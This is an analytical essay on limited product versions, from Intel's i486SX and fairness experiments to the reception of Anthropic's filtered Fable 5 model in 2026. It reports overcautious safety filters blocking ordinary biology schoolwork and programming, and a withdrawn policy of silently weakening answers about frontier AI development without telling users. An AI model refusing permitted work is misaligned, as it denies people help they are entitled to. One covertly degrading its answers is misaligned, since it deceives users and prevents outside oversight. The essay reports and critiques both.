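Suppose vetted defenders use Mythos to find a flaw in January, and an open-weight model that can find the same flaw appears in July. If everyone has installed a patch by May, the limit has prevented an attack. If patching takes until October, attackers have three months to use the flaw. They could have had nine months without the limit, so the delay still reduced the risk overall, though it may not have protected a company attacked in August. Patching has become the bottleneck, as Anthropic found with its Glasswing partners, so a longer head start won't help much unless defenders also patch faster.

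A limit can stop some attacks permanently, because someone who wanted to cause trouble one afternoon may lose interest long before a free model offers the same capability. Attackers who turn to other tools may also be easier to catch. The NCSC says current attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future versions may be stealthier.

There are fewer ways to use a delay to prevent harm in biology than in software, because nobody can protect people from a new virus the way a company patches a software flaw. The extra months help only if governments and companies use them to prepare, for example by improving vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

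Stronger models make this harder. As F grows, attackers have reason to spend more on getting around the limit, so a filter that was good enough for one model may not be for the next. In November 2026 Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing launches among the voluntary steps that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described on 30 November. Fable 5.2 remains on sale because the pause covers new models.

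Anthropic presented Fable 5 in June as a way to give the public a Mythos-class model without its dangerous uses. With the pause, it has accepted that it can't yet do the same for its next models. For now, that leaves it with the bluntest option from the hypothetical chip market, which is to withhold the full product from general sale.

Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the next model's pretraining, the stage at which it learns from large amounts of text. The delay was partly to give the company time to secure the model's weights. Weight security also affects misuse, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

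Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends heavily on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them. The earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI's abilities to advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. But one company's restraint affects only its own models. Amodei also wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a competitor with weaker filters could soon offer attackers what Anthropic is holding back.

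Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that even a slowdown across the whole United States would be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risks from AI very small, far longer than the US lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Lifland's main concern is keeping control of superintelligent AI, which may well take longer than fixing software. For misuse, a lead of some months could be enough to patch the most important programs, but it is much too short for equipment in power stations and hospitals that goes years between updates.

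## Crippleware: why buyers resent a disabled product

Many buyers care how a maker produced a limited version, although the theory of damaged goods assumes that they only compare what it does with what it costs. Programmers have a hostile word, *crippleware*, for the products they object to. The Jargon File, an old glossary of hacker slang, gives the word several senses. One is software from which the maker has deliberately removed an important function so that users will pay for a working version. Another is hardware that the maker has deliberately crippled and that a trivial change would upgrade, and the glossary gives the i486SX as an "excellent example".

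Crippleware is a product with an ability that its maker built in and then locked. A cheap calculator that can't draw graphs is crippleware if the maker locked its graphing function, but merely basic if it never had one, even though both calculators do the same sums.

Whether people call a product crippleware depends on what they have heard about it, whereas "damaged good" is defined by the seller's costs, which buyers rarely know. FedEx customers who didn't know that the company was holding back their packages had nothing to resent. The i486SX, on the other hand, kept its bad name after the reason for it was gone. Later SX chips were simply basic 486s, but the Jargon File still gives the chip as its example of crippleware, while mentioning that only some early versions had the disabled floating-point unit.

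### Fair prices and what people compare them with

*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver on which prices people consider fair. In one scenario, a hardware shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% of respondents called this unfair. In another, a grocer who has paid 30 cents more for each lettuce charges customers 30 cents more, and 79% found this acceptable.

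They explain the difference with a principle called dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to the terms of a "reference transaction", such as the last price they paid or the usual market price, and accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may therefore pass on higher costs, but it may not increase its profit by giving customers worse terms than the reference.

The surveys didn't cover limited versions of a product, and the principle doesn't settle the case of the i486SX. Before April 1991, anyone who wanted a 486 had to buy the full chip. Compared with that, the SX was an extra, cheaper choice, and nobody had lost anything. But if the comparison is with a fully working 486 at $258, which Intel could evidently have made, then Intel had taken a floating-point unit away from every SX buyer.

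Small changes in wording can affect what people compare a price to. When a car dealer took advantage of a shortage by charging $200 above list price, only 29% of respondents found it acceptable. When the dealer had been selling at $200 below list price and ended the discount, 58% did. The price rose by $200 in both cases, but many people saw the surcharge as a loss and the end of the discount as a missed bonus.

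Costs also affect these judgements. Most respondents (62%) accepted that a landlord could charge more rent in one of two identical buildings because its foundation had cost more. Intel had no such cost difference to justify the price gap between the early SX and the 486DX. DX buyers could also estimate how much of their $588 was profit, because Intel sold the same die for $258.

### Six experiments on disabled products

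*Consumer Response to Versioning* (Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan, 2011) tested whether people hold the production method itself against a product. Participants read a description, usually presented as a magazine article, of how a company made the lesser of two models. They rated how unfair, unethical and unacceptable the method was on seven-point scales, which the researchers averaged, and said how much they liked the product or wanted to buy it. The table shows the main comparison in each study. The first study's product scale is reversed here so that higher scores in the last column always mean more interest in the product.

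| Study | Participants | Product | Comparison | Unfairness (1–7) | Interest in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Printer | Slowed by an added chip / no information | 4.7 / 3.3 | 4.8 / 8.9 (1–13) |
| 2 | 135 | Smartphone | Features blocked by extra code / separate software | 4.6 / 3.2 | 2.6 / 3.9 (1–7) |
| 3 | 90 | MP3 player | Memory chip removed from the better model / added to the lesser one | 5.3 / 4.2 | 5.5 / 7.3 (1–13) |
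| 4 | 84 | MP3 player | Memory chip disconnected but left inside / removed and destroyed | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.9 / 3.6 (1–7) |
| 5 | 203 | Printer | Slowed by an added chip / speeded up by one | 4.9 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 8.9 (1–13) |
| 6 | 77 | DVD player | Worse chip fitted at the last step / at an early step | 5.2 / 4.5 | −0.4 / 1.2 (−3 to +3) |

The researchers modelled the first study on IBM's slowed-down laser printer. Participants chose between two brands of printer that both produced 15 pages a minute. One of the brands also made a model that produced 24. Some participants read that this company made its slower printer by adding a chip to a finished fast one. Others read that it made the fast printer by adding a chip to the slower one, and a control group read nothing about production. The control group and those who read about the speed-up gave the same ratings, on average leaning towards the brand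 that made both models. Those who read about the slowing-down leaned towards its rival.

Gershoff and colleagues trace the resentment partly to a broken norm. People expect a company to spend more on a better product, or at least not to spend extra on a worse one. The evidence fits the second, weaker expectation better. When asked which printer took more money, time and effort to make, the control group averaged 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly toward the faster printer. So people may have no firm belief that fast printers cost more to make, but still object when a company pays to make one slow.

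The second study tested the norm directly, with a phone whose maker had added code to block Bluetooth, video and some of the storage. Some participants also read that this was very common in electronics and that companies such as Apple, Sony and IBM did similar things. They gave lower unfairness ratings than participants who didn't read this (an average of 4.1 versus 5.0) and were more interested in buying the phone (3.2 versus 2.1). But they still preferred a phone whose maker had written separate software for it.

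The other cause is similarity. The more the lesser product resembles the full version, the more naturally people judge it against that version. In the third study, the company made its 256-megabyte MP3 player by removing a costly chip from the 512-megabyte one. The average unfairness rating was 5.8 when both players had the same colour case and 4.9 when one was silver and the other blue, although people liked the two colours equally. In the fifth study, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.3 when the two printers were in different shops instead of on the same shelf. In the sixth, people objected less when the company fitted the worse chip before assembling the rest of the DVD player.

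The fourth study comes closest to the early i486SX. In both conditions the company disconnected a memory chip in the player, but in one it also removed the chip and destroyed it. The two players worked identically, and people thought destroying the chip was fairer than leaving it inside, even though destroying a good chip is more wasteful. This counts against the idea that they mainly objected to waste. It also suggests that Intel chose the more offensive way to limit a chip when it left in an intact floating-point unit that needed only one wire to work.

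Giving the versions different-coloured cases did more to make people willing to buy the player than to make removing memory seem fair. People still rated removing memory as less fair than adding it (4.9 against 4.3 for unfairness), but they were almost equally willing to buy the player (6.7 and 7.0 on the 13-point scale). In Columbia Business School's *Fair Difference* (2013), Kivetz advises companies to use such cosmetic differences and to explain carefully how limited versions benefit customers. The original article is more cautious, because customers who see through the different colours may also feel manipulated by the company.

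These experiments probably overstate how many sales a company would lose. Nobody spent their own money, and most participants came from universities. In the studies with a rival brand, the rival's product performed just as well, and in the one that gave prices it cost the same, so participants gave up nothing by switching. Participants had also just read about the production method, which most shoppers never hear about. They weren't told that without the limited version the company might not have offered a cheap model at all, and the researchers suggest that this information might reverse the reaction.

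### Evidence from other settings

A field study by Anderson and Simester (2008), which Gershoff and colleagues discuss, found a similar pattern in actual sales. A clothing catalogue charged extra for its largest sizes. Customers whose size was just above the cut-off were less likely to buy than those well above it. The extra charge seems to have put people off most when someone only slightly smaller was paying less.

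The closest thing to a replication is a German survey about tights, printers and washing machines, reported in *Versioning, Price Fairness and Purchase Decision* (Werner, Brusch and Bürks-Arndt, 2020). The researchers made each basic product worse in two ways, by removing something or by adding something that reduced its quality, and priced both versions 20% lower. They also made it better in two ways, by adding something or by removing something that held it back, and priced those versions 20% higher.

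Few of the 184 respondents in the analysis wanted the worse versions. When asked to choose, 5.6% picked the worse tights, 12.3% the worse printer and 12.3% the worse washing machine. The worse versions also got the lowest fairness ratings. On a five-point scale, the basic printers averaged 3.25, those with something removed 2.89, and those with something added to slow them down 2.75.

Werner and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that people punish companies for how they make a product. Taking something out is an ordinary way to make a cheaper product, whereas IBM added a brake. The two methods didn't differ significantly in perceived fairness or buying intention for any of the three products. Perhaps people just thought the 20% discount was too small. They also didn't mind paying a company to remove a brake. A printer that cost 20% more because the maker had uninstalled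 a program that slowed it down attracted as much interest as any.

The survey also found that people who considered a price fair were more likely to want the product. But that doesn't show that perceived fairness caused the interest, because someone who likes an offer will probably also call its price fair. Respondents came mainly through a university and social media, so the percentages are weak evidence about shoppers in general.

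How a company explains its price also affects how fair people think it is. In *Pricing Fairness in a Pandemic*, Friedman and Toubia described a university that had moved its classes online and cut tuition by 5%. People rated the cut 6.9 out of 9 for fairness when the university said it was passing on savings, and 6.0 when it said it was making up for the worse classes. The pandemic forced that downgrade, so the result may not apply to a deliberate one. If it does, Intel had a better explanation for the SX's lower price in 1992, when it could cite a smaller die, than in 1991, when it could cite only a missing function.

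### What people said about the i486SX, and what they bought

The trade press noticed the scheme within weeks of the launch. In May 1991, Tredennick called it "blatantly avaricious" and wondered whether Intel had finally gone too far. In the August 1992 Usenet discussion that Shaver started, one participant called the SX a "big scam" because disabling part of the chip was more work, yet the result was cheaper. Gershoff and colleagues later found almost the same reason for buyers' resentment in their experiments. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the SX was a scam and couldn't see why anyone would buy one.

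Others in the thread defended the SX. One argued that customers were "buying the technology, not the plastic & silicon", and that it made sense to buy a $90 SX instead of a $300 DX and add the coprocessor in a couple of years, when it might cost $50. Another expected to save about $500 on a computer and upgrade later for $100. Others disputed that the SX took more work to make.

People's opinions on whether the SX was a scam were a poor guide to whether they would buy one. One participant called it "a HUGE scam" but then recommended a $299 SX circuit board that they owned and thought excellent. Their reason was that the owner could later swap the chip for a DX. Someone else wrote that the SX wasn't really a scam, but that they wouldn't buy one.

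The SX did sell. *PC Market Centers On Growing 486 Family* (Slater, 1994) reports that SX chips made up half of the 486 market in 1993, with the DX and the faster DX2 sharing the other half. Intel's annual profit first exceeded $1 billion in 1992, which the company's annual report attributed largely to demand for the 486 family as a whole. A note below a web copy of Tredennick's column calls the SX "a big success", but it is undated and gives no figures.

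Strong sales of the 486SX don't show that buyers had accepted a disabled chip. By 1993 the SX no longer had a disabled part, and it was much cheaper. *Multivendor 386/486 Market Burgeoning* (Slater, 1993) names the SX's falling price as one cause of the growth in 486 sales, and lists the 25-MHz SX at $123 when the cheapest DX cost $317. No separate shipment figures seem to be public for 1991 and early 1992, when the SX was a damaged good. The SX may have sold well because it was cheap, and many people who bought a computer with one had probably never heard of the disabled unit.

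### Paying to unlock hardware one already owns

Intel tried something closer to pure crippleware in September 2010. Owners of computers with a Pentium G6951 processor could pay $50 for a card with a code that turned on extra cache. The code also turned on hyper-threading, which lets each processor core work on two streams of instructions at once. Technology writers objected much as people had in 1992. Gershoff and colleagues collected some of the reactions, including "You shouldn't have to pay $50 for a code to turn those on". Intel extended the scheme to a few more processors in 2011 and ended it the same year.

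BMW met the same objection with heated seats. In July 2022 news spread that drivers in South Korea could turn on the heating already built into their seats for about $18 a month, or pay once to keep it. In September 2023 Pieter Nota, BMW's head of sales, said the company had stopped. Customers hadn't taken to it and felt they were paying twice, which Nota denied. BMW went back to fitting heated seats at the factory or leaving them out, but kept selling software features, such as parking assistance, after purchase.

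Experiments with phone and car owners suggest why people object to such offers. Phone owners would pay less to activate a memory chip already inside their phone than to add the same amount of memory from outside. They felt the built-in chip was already theirs and the company was betraying them by charging for it. Car owners reacted similarly to a built-in rear-view camera, but not to pre-installed driving software. BMW eventually made a similar distinction between seats and software. People also felt less betrayed when a dealer did the upgrade than when they had to switch the part on themselves, which made it obvious that the part had been there all along.

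This objection applied less to the 487SX upgrade of 1991. Many of its buyers were also paying for a function they already had in disabled form, but Intel gave them a second chip, whereas in 2010 it gave buyers a code.

Neither Intel in 2010 nor BMW appears to have published how many customers paid. The Intel cards may have failed because few people wanted a slightly faster budget processor. BMW's case is better evidence that resentment reduced sales, because Nota, a BMW executive, said it did, but he may also have wanted to help the company move past an unpopular decision.

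### Who refuses to buy and who only complains

The i486SX, the upgrade cards and the heated seats differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a single cause, but together with the experiments they suggest when resentment will affect sales.

People refuse a purchase most readily when they have an easy alternative. In surveys by Kahneman and colleagues, 68% said they would go to a chemist five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. Switching was even easier in the experiments by Gershoff and colleagues. But someone who refused an SX in 1992 had to pay far more for a DX or settle for an older 386.

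The size of the discount probably matters too, although none of these experiments varied it. Most of the German participants declined a 20% discount. The SX cost 56% less than the DX at launch, and a buyer can think the seller is greedy and still accept a discount that large.

Buyers' reactions also depend on whether they want the missing part. Most people who bought an SX would never have used the floating-point unit, so they had no practical reason to act on any resentment. The loudest critics were enthusiasts who cared how chips worked. By contrast, almost anyone will want a heated seat on a cold morning. The best limit in McAfee's theory takes away nothing low-value buyers care about, so it is also the least likely to turn complaints into lost sales.

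People seem to mind a limit less when they choose it at purchase than when the seller later charges them to remove it. The cheaper version looks like a discount in the shop, but once they own it, the locked part feels like their property, and only the maker can sell them access to it. Kahneman and colleagues found the strongest disapproval in a similar situation, where 91% thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent by an extra $40 a month after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby and was unlikely to move.

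Complaints can be expensive for a seller even after the sale. Verizon sold a Motorola phone, the V710, with most of its Bluetooth functions disabled. Customers who had bought the phone brought a class action, which Verizon paid more than $10 million to settle. One reviewer offered $3,000 to the first hacker who could undo the changes.

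## How buyers received limited AI tiers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had apologised for one of the model's limits by the next day. The technology blogger Robert Scoble had never seen the AI community "so angry at a major new model release", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The article described it as reasonable to keep Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for selected customers while security teams prepared for AI-assisted attacks. Most complaints were about Fable 5's own safeguards, which rerouted elementary biology questions, interrupted ordinary programming and, in one field, made answers worse without notice. Businesses also disliked the price and a new rule that let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

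The first reactions rest on three days of use, because the US government suspended the model on 12 June.

### Blocked biology questions

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company launched Fable 5 with a biology filter it knew was too broad. Building a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, and Anthropic thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

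An unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives an idea of how broad the filter was. The tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of academic questions, to Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered them all, while Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
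| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions, school biology may have been blocked more often than virology by chance, but the filter, which was meant to stop weapons research, was clearly blocking schoolwork. The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Instead of passing the blocked questions to Opus 4.8, it returned an error saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy.

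Professional biologists had a different complaint. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes how Anthropic promoted the launch with results in drug design, including promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Mythos 5 produced those results, but a Fable 5 customer who tried the same work would have received answers from Opus 4.8. "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you," wrote Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the word "cancer" itself triggered the filter.

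The same filter affected companies that test AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also in The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked. When Vals AI counted the blocked questions as failures, the score fell to 56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore earned about 38 points of the higher score. The same change in scoring lowered Fable 5's result on Vals AI's overall index by only about a fifth of a point.

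Other testers' figures varied just as widely. Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of its tasks, and Agents' Last Exam reported one on about 35%. Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of customers' sessions. These figures can all be right, because the tests contain different amounts of science, and most contain more than an ordinary working day does.

### Interrupted programming

The cybersecurity filter annoyed a larger group, because many of Fable 5's customers were programmers. In bug reports from the first days, users said it flagged harmless messages and refused to help edit the résumé of an application security architect. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the release "super exciting" but thought the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

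Programmers could set off the filter without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Security tests in a project, for example, might trigger a block when someone asks for help with an unrelated part. The tester who asked the MMLU questions also pointed out that when one copy of a model directs several others, a single error can stop the whole job.

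The filter blocked none of the 15 exam questions on computer security, so it may have been reacting to practical work rather than to the subject. Vals AI, however, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its cybersecurity questions. Some users had hardly run into the filters, including Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The stricter classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back on sale in July made these interruptions more common.

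### The hidden safeguard

The fiercest objections were to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety tests. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. When a request seemed to be about building a frontier language model, Fable 5 would give a less useful answer than it could have, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The paragraph's examples of such requests included work on AI chip design and on systems for training models across many processors.

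The card listed three ways of doing this. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model answered it. It could also use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights. With any of these, the user would get an answer that seemed to come from the full model.

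Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own traffic could have been much higher. If they sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened its responses to about 30% or more of their requests. Companies that build AI probably send far more than the average, which would make the share smaller.

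Anthropic limited the model to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes in full the company's explanation for hiding the limit. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could cover a narrower set of requests and affect fewer innocent users, which allowed the company to release the model sooner.

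This safeguard works only if users can't tell a weakened answer from a normal one. A researcher whose training code failed would not have known whether they had made a mistake, the model had made one, or Anthropic had interfered. Users affected by accident couldn't have reported it, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether such accidents were rare.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to the concealment much more than to the filtering. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to put visible filters on cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. But Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned AI", and could no longer trust Fable 5 for professional work on building models. Lambert also asked why Anthropic had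 not used a classifier here too. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help its rivals build frontier models, but also called the original policy a serious mistake.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected other reactions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". He and several other critics suspected a commercial motive. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the company's lead would grow. His objection would also apply to a visible limit.

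Anthropic's users were also already suspicious. In April, some of its heaviest users had accused it of letting Claude's performance decline, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Some of the complaints that spring followed quiet changes to Claude Code. Users who had been wondering whether the model had become worse could now read, in a document from Anthropic, that the company would deliberately make it worse for some requests.

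On 10 June Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Users would now see when a flagged request about frontier development went to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic issued a revised system card on 11 June. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. The critics had therefore won a safeguard that might interrupt more people but would tell them whenever it did. That suggests most critics cared more about being able to trust an answer than about how many requests the safeguard affected.

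The reversal didn't satisfy everyone. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop refusing this category of request. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair trust. The Batch compared even the visible limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival applications. Anthropic has kept the limit, and as of December 2026 its Fable models still pass a narrow set of requests about frontier development to Opus 5.

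Gershoff and colleagues told participants in their versioning experiments exactly what each product did, so their results have little bearing on this episode. But they also found that people objected less to a practice they believed was common. Filters on weapons-related questions were familiar by 2026, whereas Willison thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

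### How Anthropic loosened the limits

In early August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with coursework, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks.

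The update helped professional biologists much less. The filter still caught virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update dealt with the blocked exam questions but not with Neyshabur's complaint. Researchers needed the access programme for that, and Anthropic was still setting it up.

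Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards than from the earlier ones on Fable 5. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The classifier had less to catch, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate it had become.

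Anthropic left the headline price unchanged but charged 75% less for cache reads, in which the model rereads text it has already processed. It estimated that this would lower the bill by about 25% for typical work and by up to 45% for long tasks the model does largely on its own. Those estimates imply that cache reads had made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of the bill for long tasks.

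The 30-day data rule had caused trouble from the start because some customers handle information they can't let a supplier keep. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned business buyers that safety monitoring was now close to potential government visibility. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable 5 because doing so would have let Anthropic store its secret questions.

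With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer does any human review by default. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described the data retention changes and the lower price as the big win for customers.

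As of December, Anthropic still tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those caught by the biology and frontier-development classifiers. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that these classifiers make the fewest mistakes. A customer flagged by mistake may still pay for a request that Fable never answered, and then pay separately for the answer from Opus.

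### Why Opus 5 drew less anger

The half-price Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, does not seem to have drawn a backlash like the one in June, although Anthropic was open about the model's lack of cyber training. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in The Batch, called the model a welcome update for most developers but found it more prone to making things up and worse at recalling facts than Fable 5.

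The experiments on disabled products may explain why people minded Fable 5's limits more than Opus 5's. People in those experiments objected more when a company removed a part than when it had never added one. Fable 5 has Mythos 5's abilities behind a filter, whereas Opus 5 never received the relevant training.

Opus 5 is not a clean test of that idea, though, because its classifiers also lock part of its ability. More importantly, its limits got in the way much less, which may be enough to explain why people complained less. Its cyber filter was lighter, and questions about biology and chemistry did not trigger a fallback, because Anthropic considered Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields.

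The Batch's list of problems that Opus 5 fixed supports this simpler explanation. The problems were Fable's frequent refusals of harmless science questions, its absence from most subscription plans, its high price and the data rule. Customers would notice all four in use or on a bill, and none concerns how Anthropic made the model. This is only one newsletter's summary, but it would presumably have mentioned locked abilities if buyers had felt strongly about them.

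Timing probably helped Opus 5's reception too. The fairness surveys by Kahneman and colleagues suggest that buyers would have compared it with the last terms they had. Those were Fable 5's, whose filters were stricter than anything Anthropic's customers were used to. When Opus 5 arrived six weeks later, it looked less restrictive by comparison, and it cost less. Had Anthropic released the two models in the opposite order, customers might have resented Opus 5's cyber filter more.

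Anthropic's justification may also have softened the reaction to both models. In the experiments, companies disabled products to sell a better one, and participants read nothing about safety. The Batch and Lambert both accepted at least some visible limits as safety measures. Nobody appears to have run an experiment describing the same limited model to different groups of buyers as locked, untrained, a safety measure or a cheaper option.

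### What businesses bought

The best public data on adoption come from Ramp, a company that handles payments for American businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in roughly the first month after Fable 5 returned to sale, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made up 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models.

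Fable's share then stopped growing. It was still about 11% in late August, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), a Financial Times article based partly on Ramp's data. Opus 5 had already overtaken it. A post with the same title (Willison, 2026) lists Ramp's July figures for individual Claude models. Opus 4.8, the older model that was answering Fable's blocked questions, took 28% of the spending and Fable 5 took 8%. The ten models listed account for only 63% of the total, which may be why Fable's share looks lower there.

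Ramp blames Fable 5's price, as did the analysts and investors who spoke to the Financial Times. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, an investor in Anthropic. The comparison with OpenAI's Sol supports this explanation. Sol also had strict cyber safeguards, but it cost half as much as Fable 5 and was far more popular among OpenAI's customers than Fable 5 was among Anthropic's, so businesses were evidently willing to buy a model with a cyber filter. *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut Sol's price by another 20% in August.

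Buyers were also moving away from the most expensive models in general. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models, among which it counts Opus, Sol and Fable, fell from an August peak of 53% of tokens to 45%. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for all staff. This shift would have held Fable back even without its filters.

The change to the biology filter on 7 August is a rough test of whether the limits themselves put buyers off. If blocked biology questions had been keeping many businesses away, Fable's share should have risen afterwards, but it was about 11% both before and after. This is weak evidence, because Opus 5 had gone on sale two weeks earlier and was drawing customers away. Probably few companies in Ramp's data do much biology, and those that do professional research would have gained little from the change.

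The filters may also have reduced demand by making Fable 5 look less capable to buyers. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 17.1% for Fable 5 and 26.9% for the cheaper Opus 5. Fable 5 scored zero on every task in which its safeguards intervened. A buyer who compared the two scores would reasonably choose Opus 5 as the better and cheaper model, and might never learn how much of the difference came from the filters.

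Scarce computing capacity limited a different group of customers, those on subscription plans. Anthropic included Fable 5 in these plans at launch, but because it could not predict demand, it planned to remove the model on 23 June and require subscribers to buy credits to use it after that. The suspension took away most of that introductory period. Opus 5 was available to subscribers on the $20 plan. The limit on subscribers should have had little effect on Ramp's figures for Fable, since those figures cover businesses that pay by the token, which Anthropic did not limit in this way.

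Hammond reports that the suspension was largely responsible for Anthropic's slower revenue growth in June, but by July its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. MEXC reported that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had guessed the dispute would help the company, because buyers often take regulators' attention as proof that a model is powerful. By August, analysts and investors thought price and performance influenced customers' choices more than political uncertainty did.

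Kharazian did think the data rule had reduced Fable's adoption. Anthropic announced the 30-day requirement itself at the launch, three days before the government intervened, although the Financial Times describes it as imposed by the Trump administration. A bank or law firm that can't accept the rule won't buy the model at any price, so Anthropic could have lost customers over it even if most customers never triggered a filter.

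There is little direct evidence that customers left because of the filters. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions. Perla's business benefits when people use several models, and Axios gives no numbers. The experiments by Gershoff and colleagues suggest that some buyers would switch, but with Opus 5 on sale at half the price, buyers had a strong reason to switch even without resentment.

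Ramp's sample also leans towards technology companies, and Kharazian suspects that Fable's true share of business use was even lower. A breakdown by industry would help most in judging whether the filters were driving buyers away. If they were, biotechnology companies should have spent a smaller share of their AI budgets on Fable 5 than software companies with similar budgets, and security companies should have increased their spending after the cyber filter loosened in September. Neither Ramp nor Anthropic appears to have published such figures.

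## When one limit serves both safety and profit

A limit is dual-purpose if it earns its maker more than selling the full product to everyone would and also reduces the harm buyers can do to others. The i486SX's lack of a working floating-point unit met only the first condition, since such a unit put nobody in danger. A filter on an AI model's hacking ability could meet both.

This definition covers a limit's effects, but arguments about AI tiers are usually about the maker's reasons. A limit can both prevent some harm and make money, even if the maker adopted it for only one of those reasons. The maker's reason is easiest to see when one of those effects disappears, because the maker then has to decide whether to keep the limit. That happened with the weak encryption that American companies sold abroad in the 1990s, the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS), and some of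 Nvidia's chips.

### Export-grade encryption

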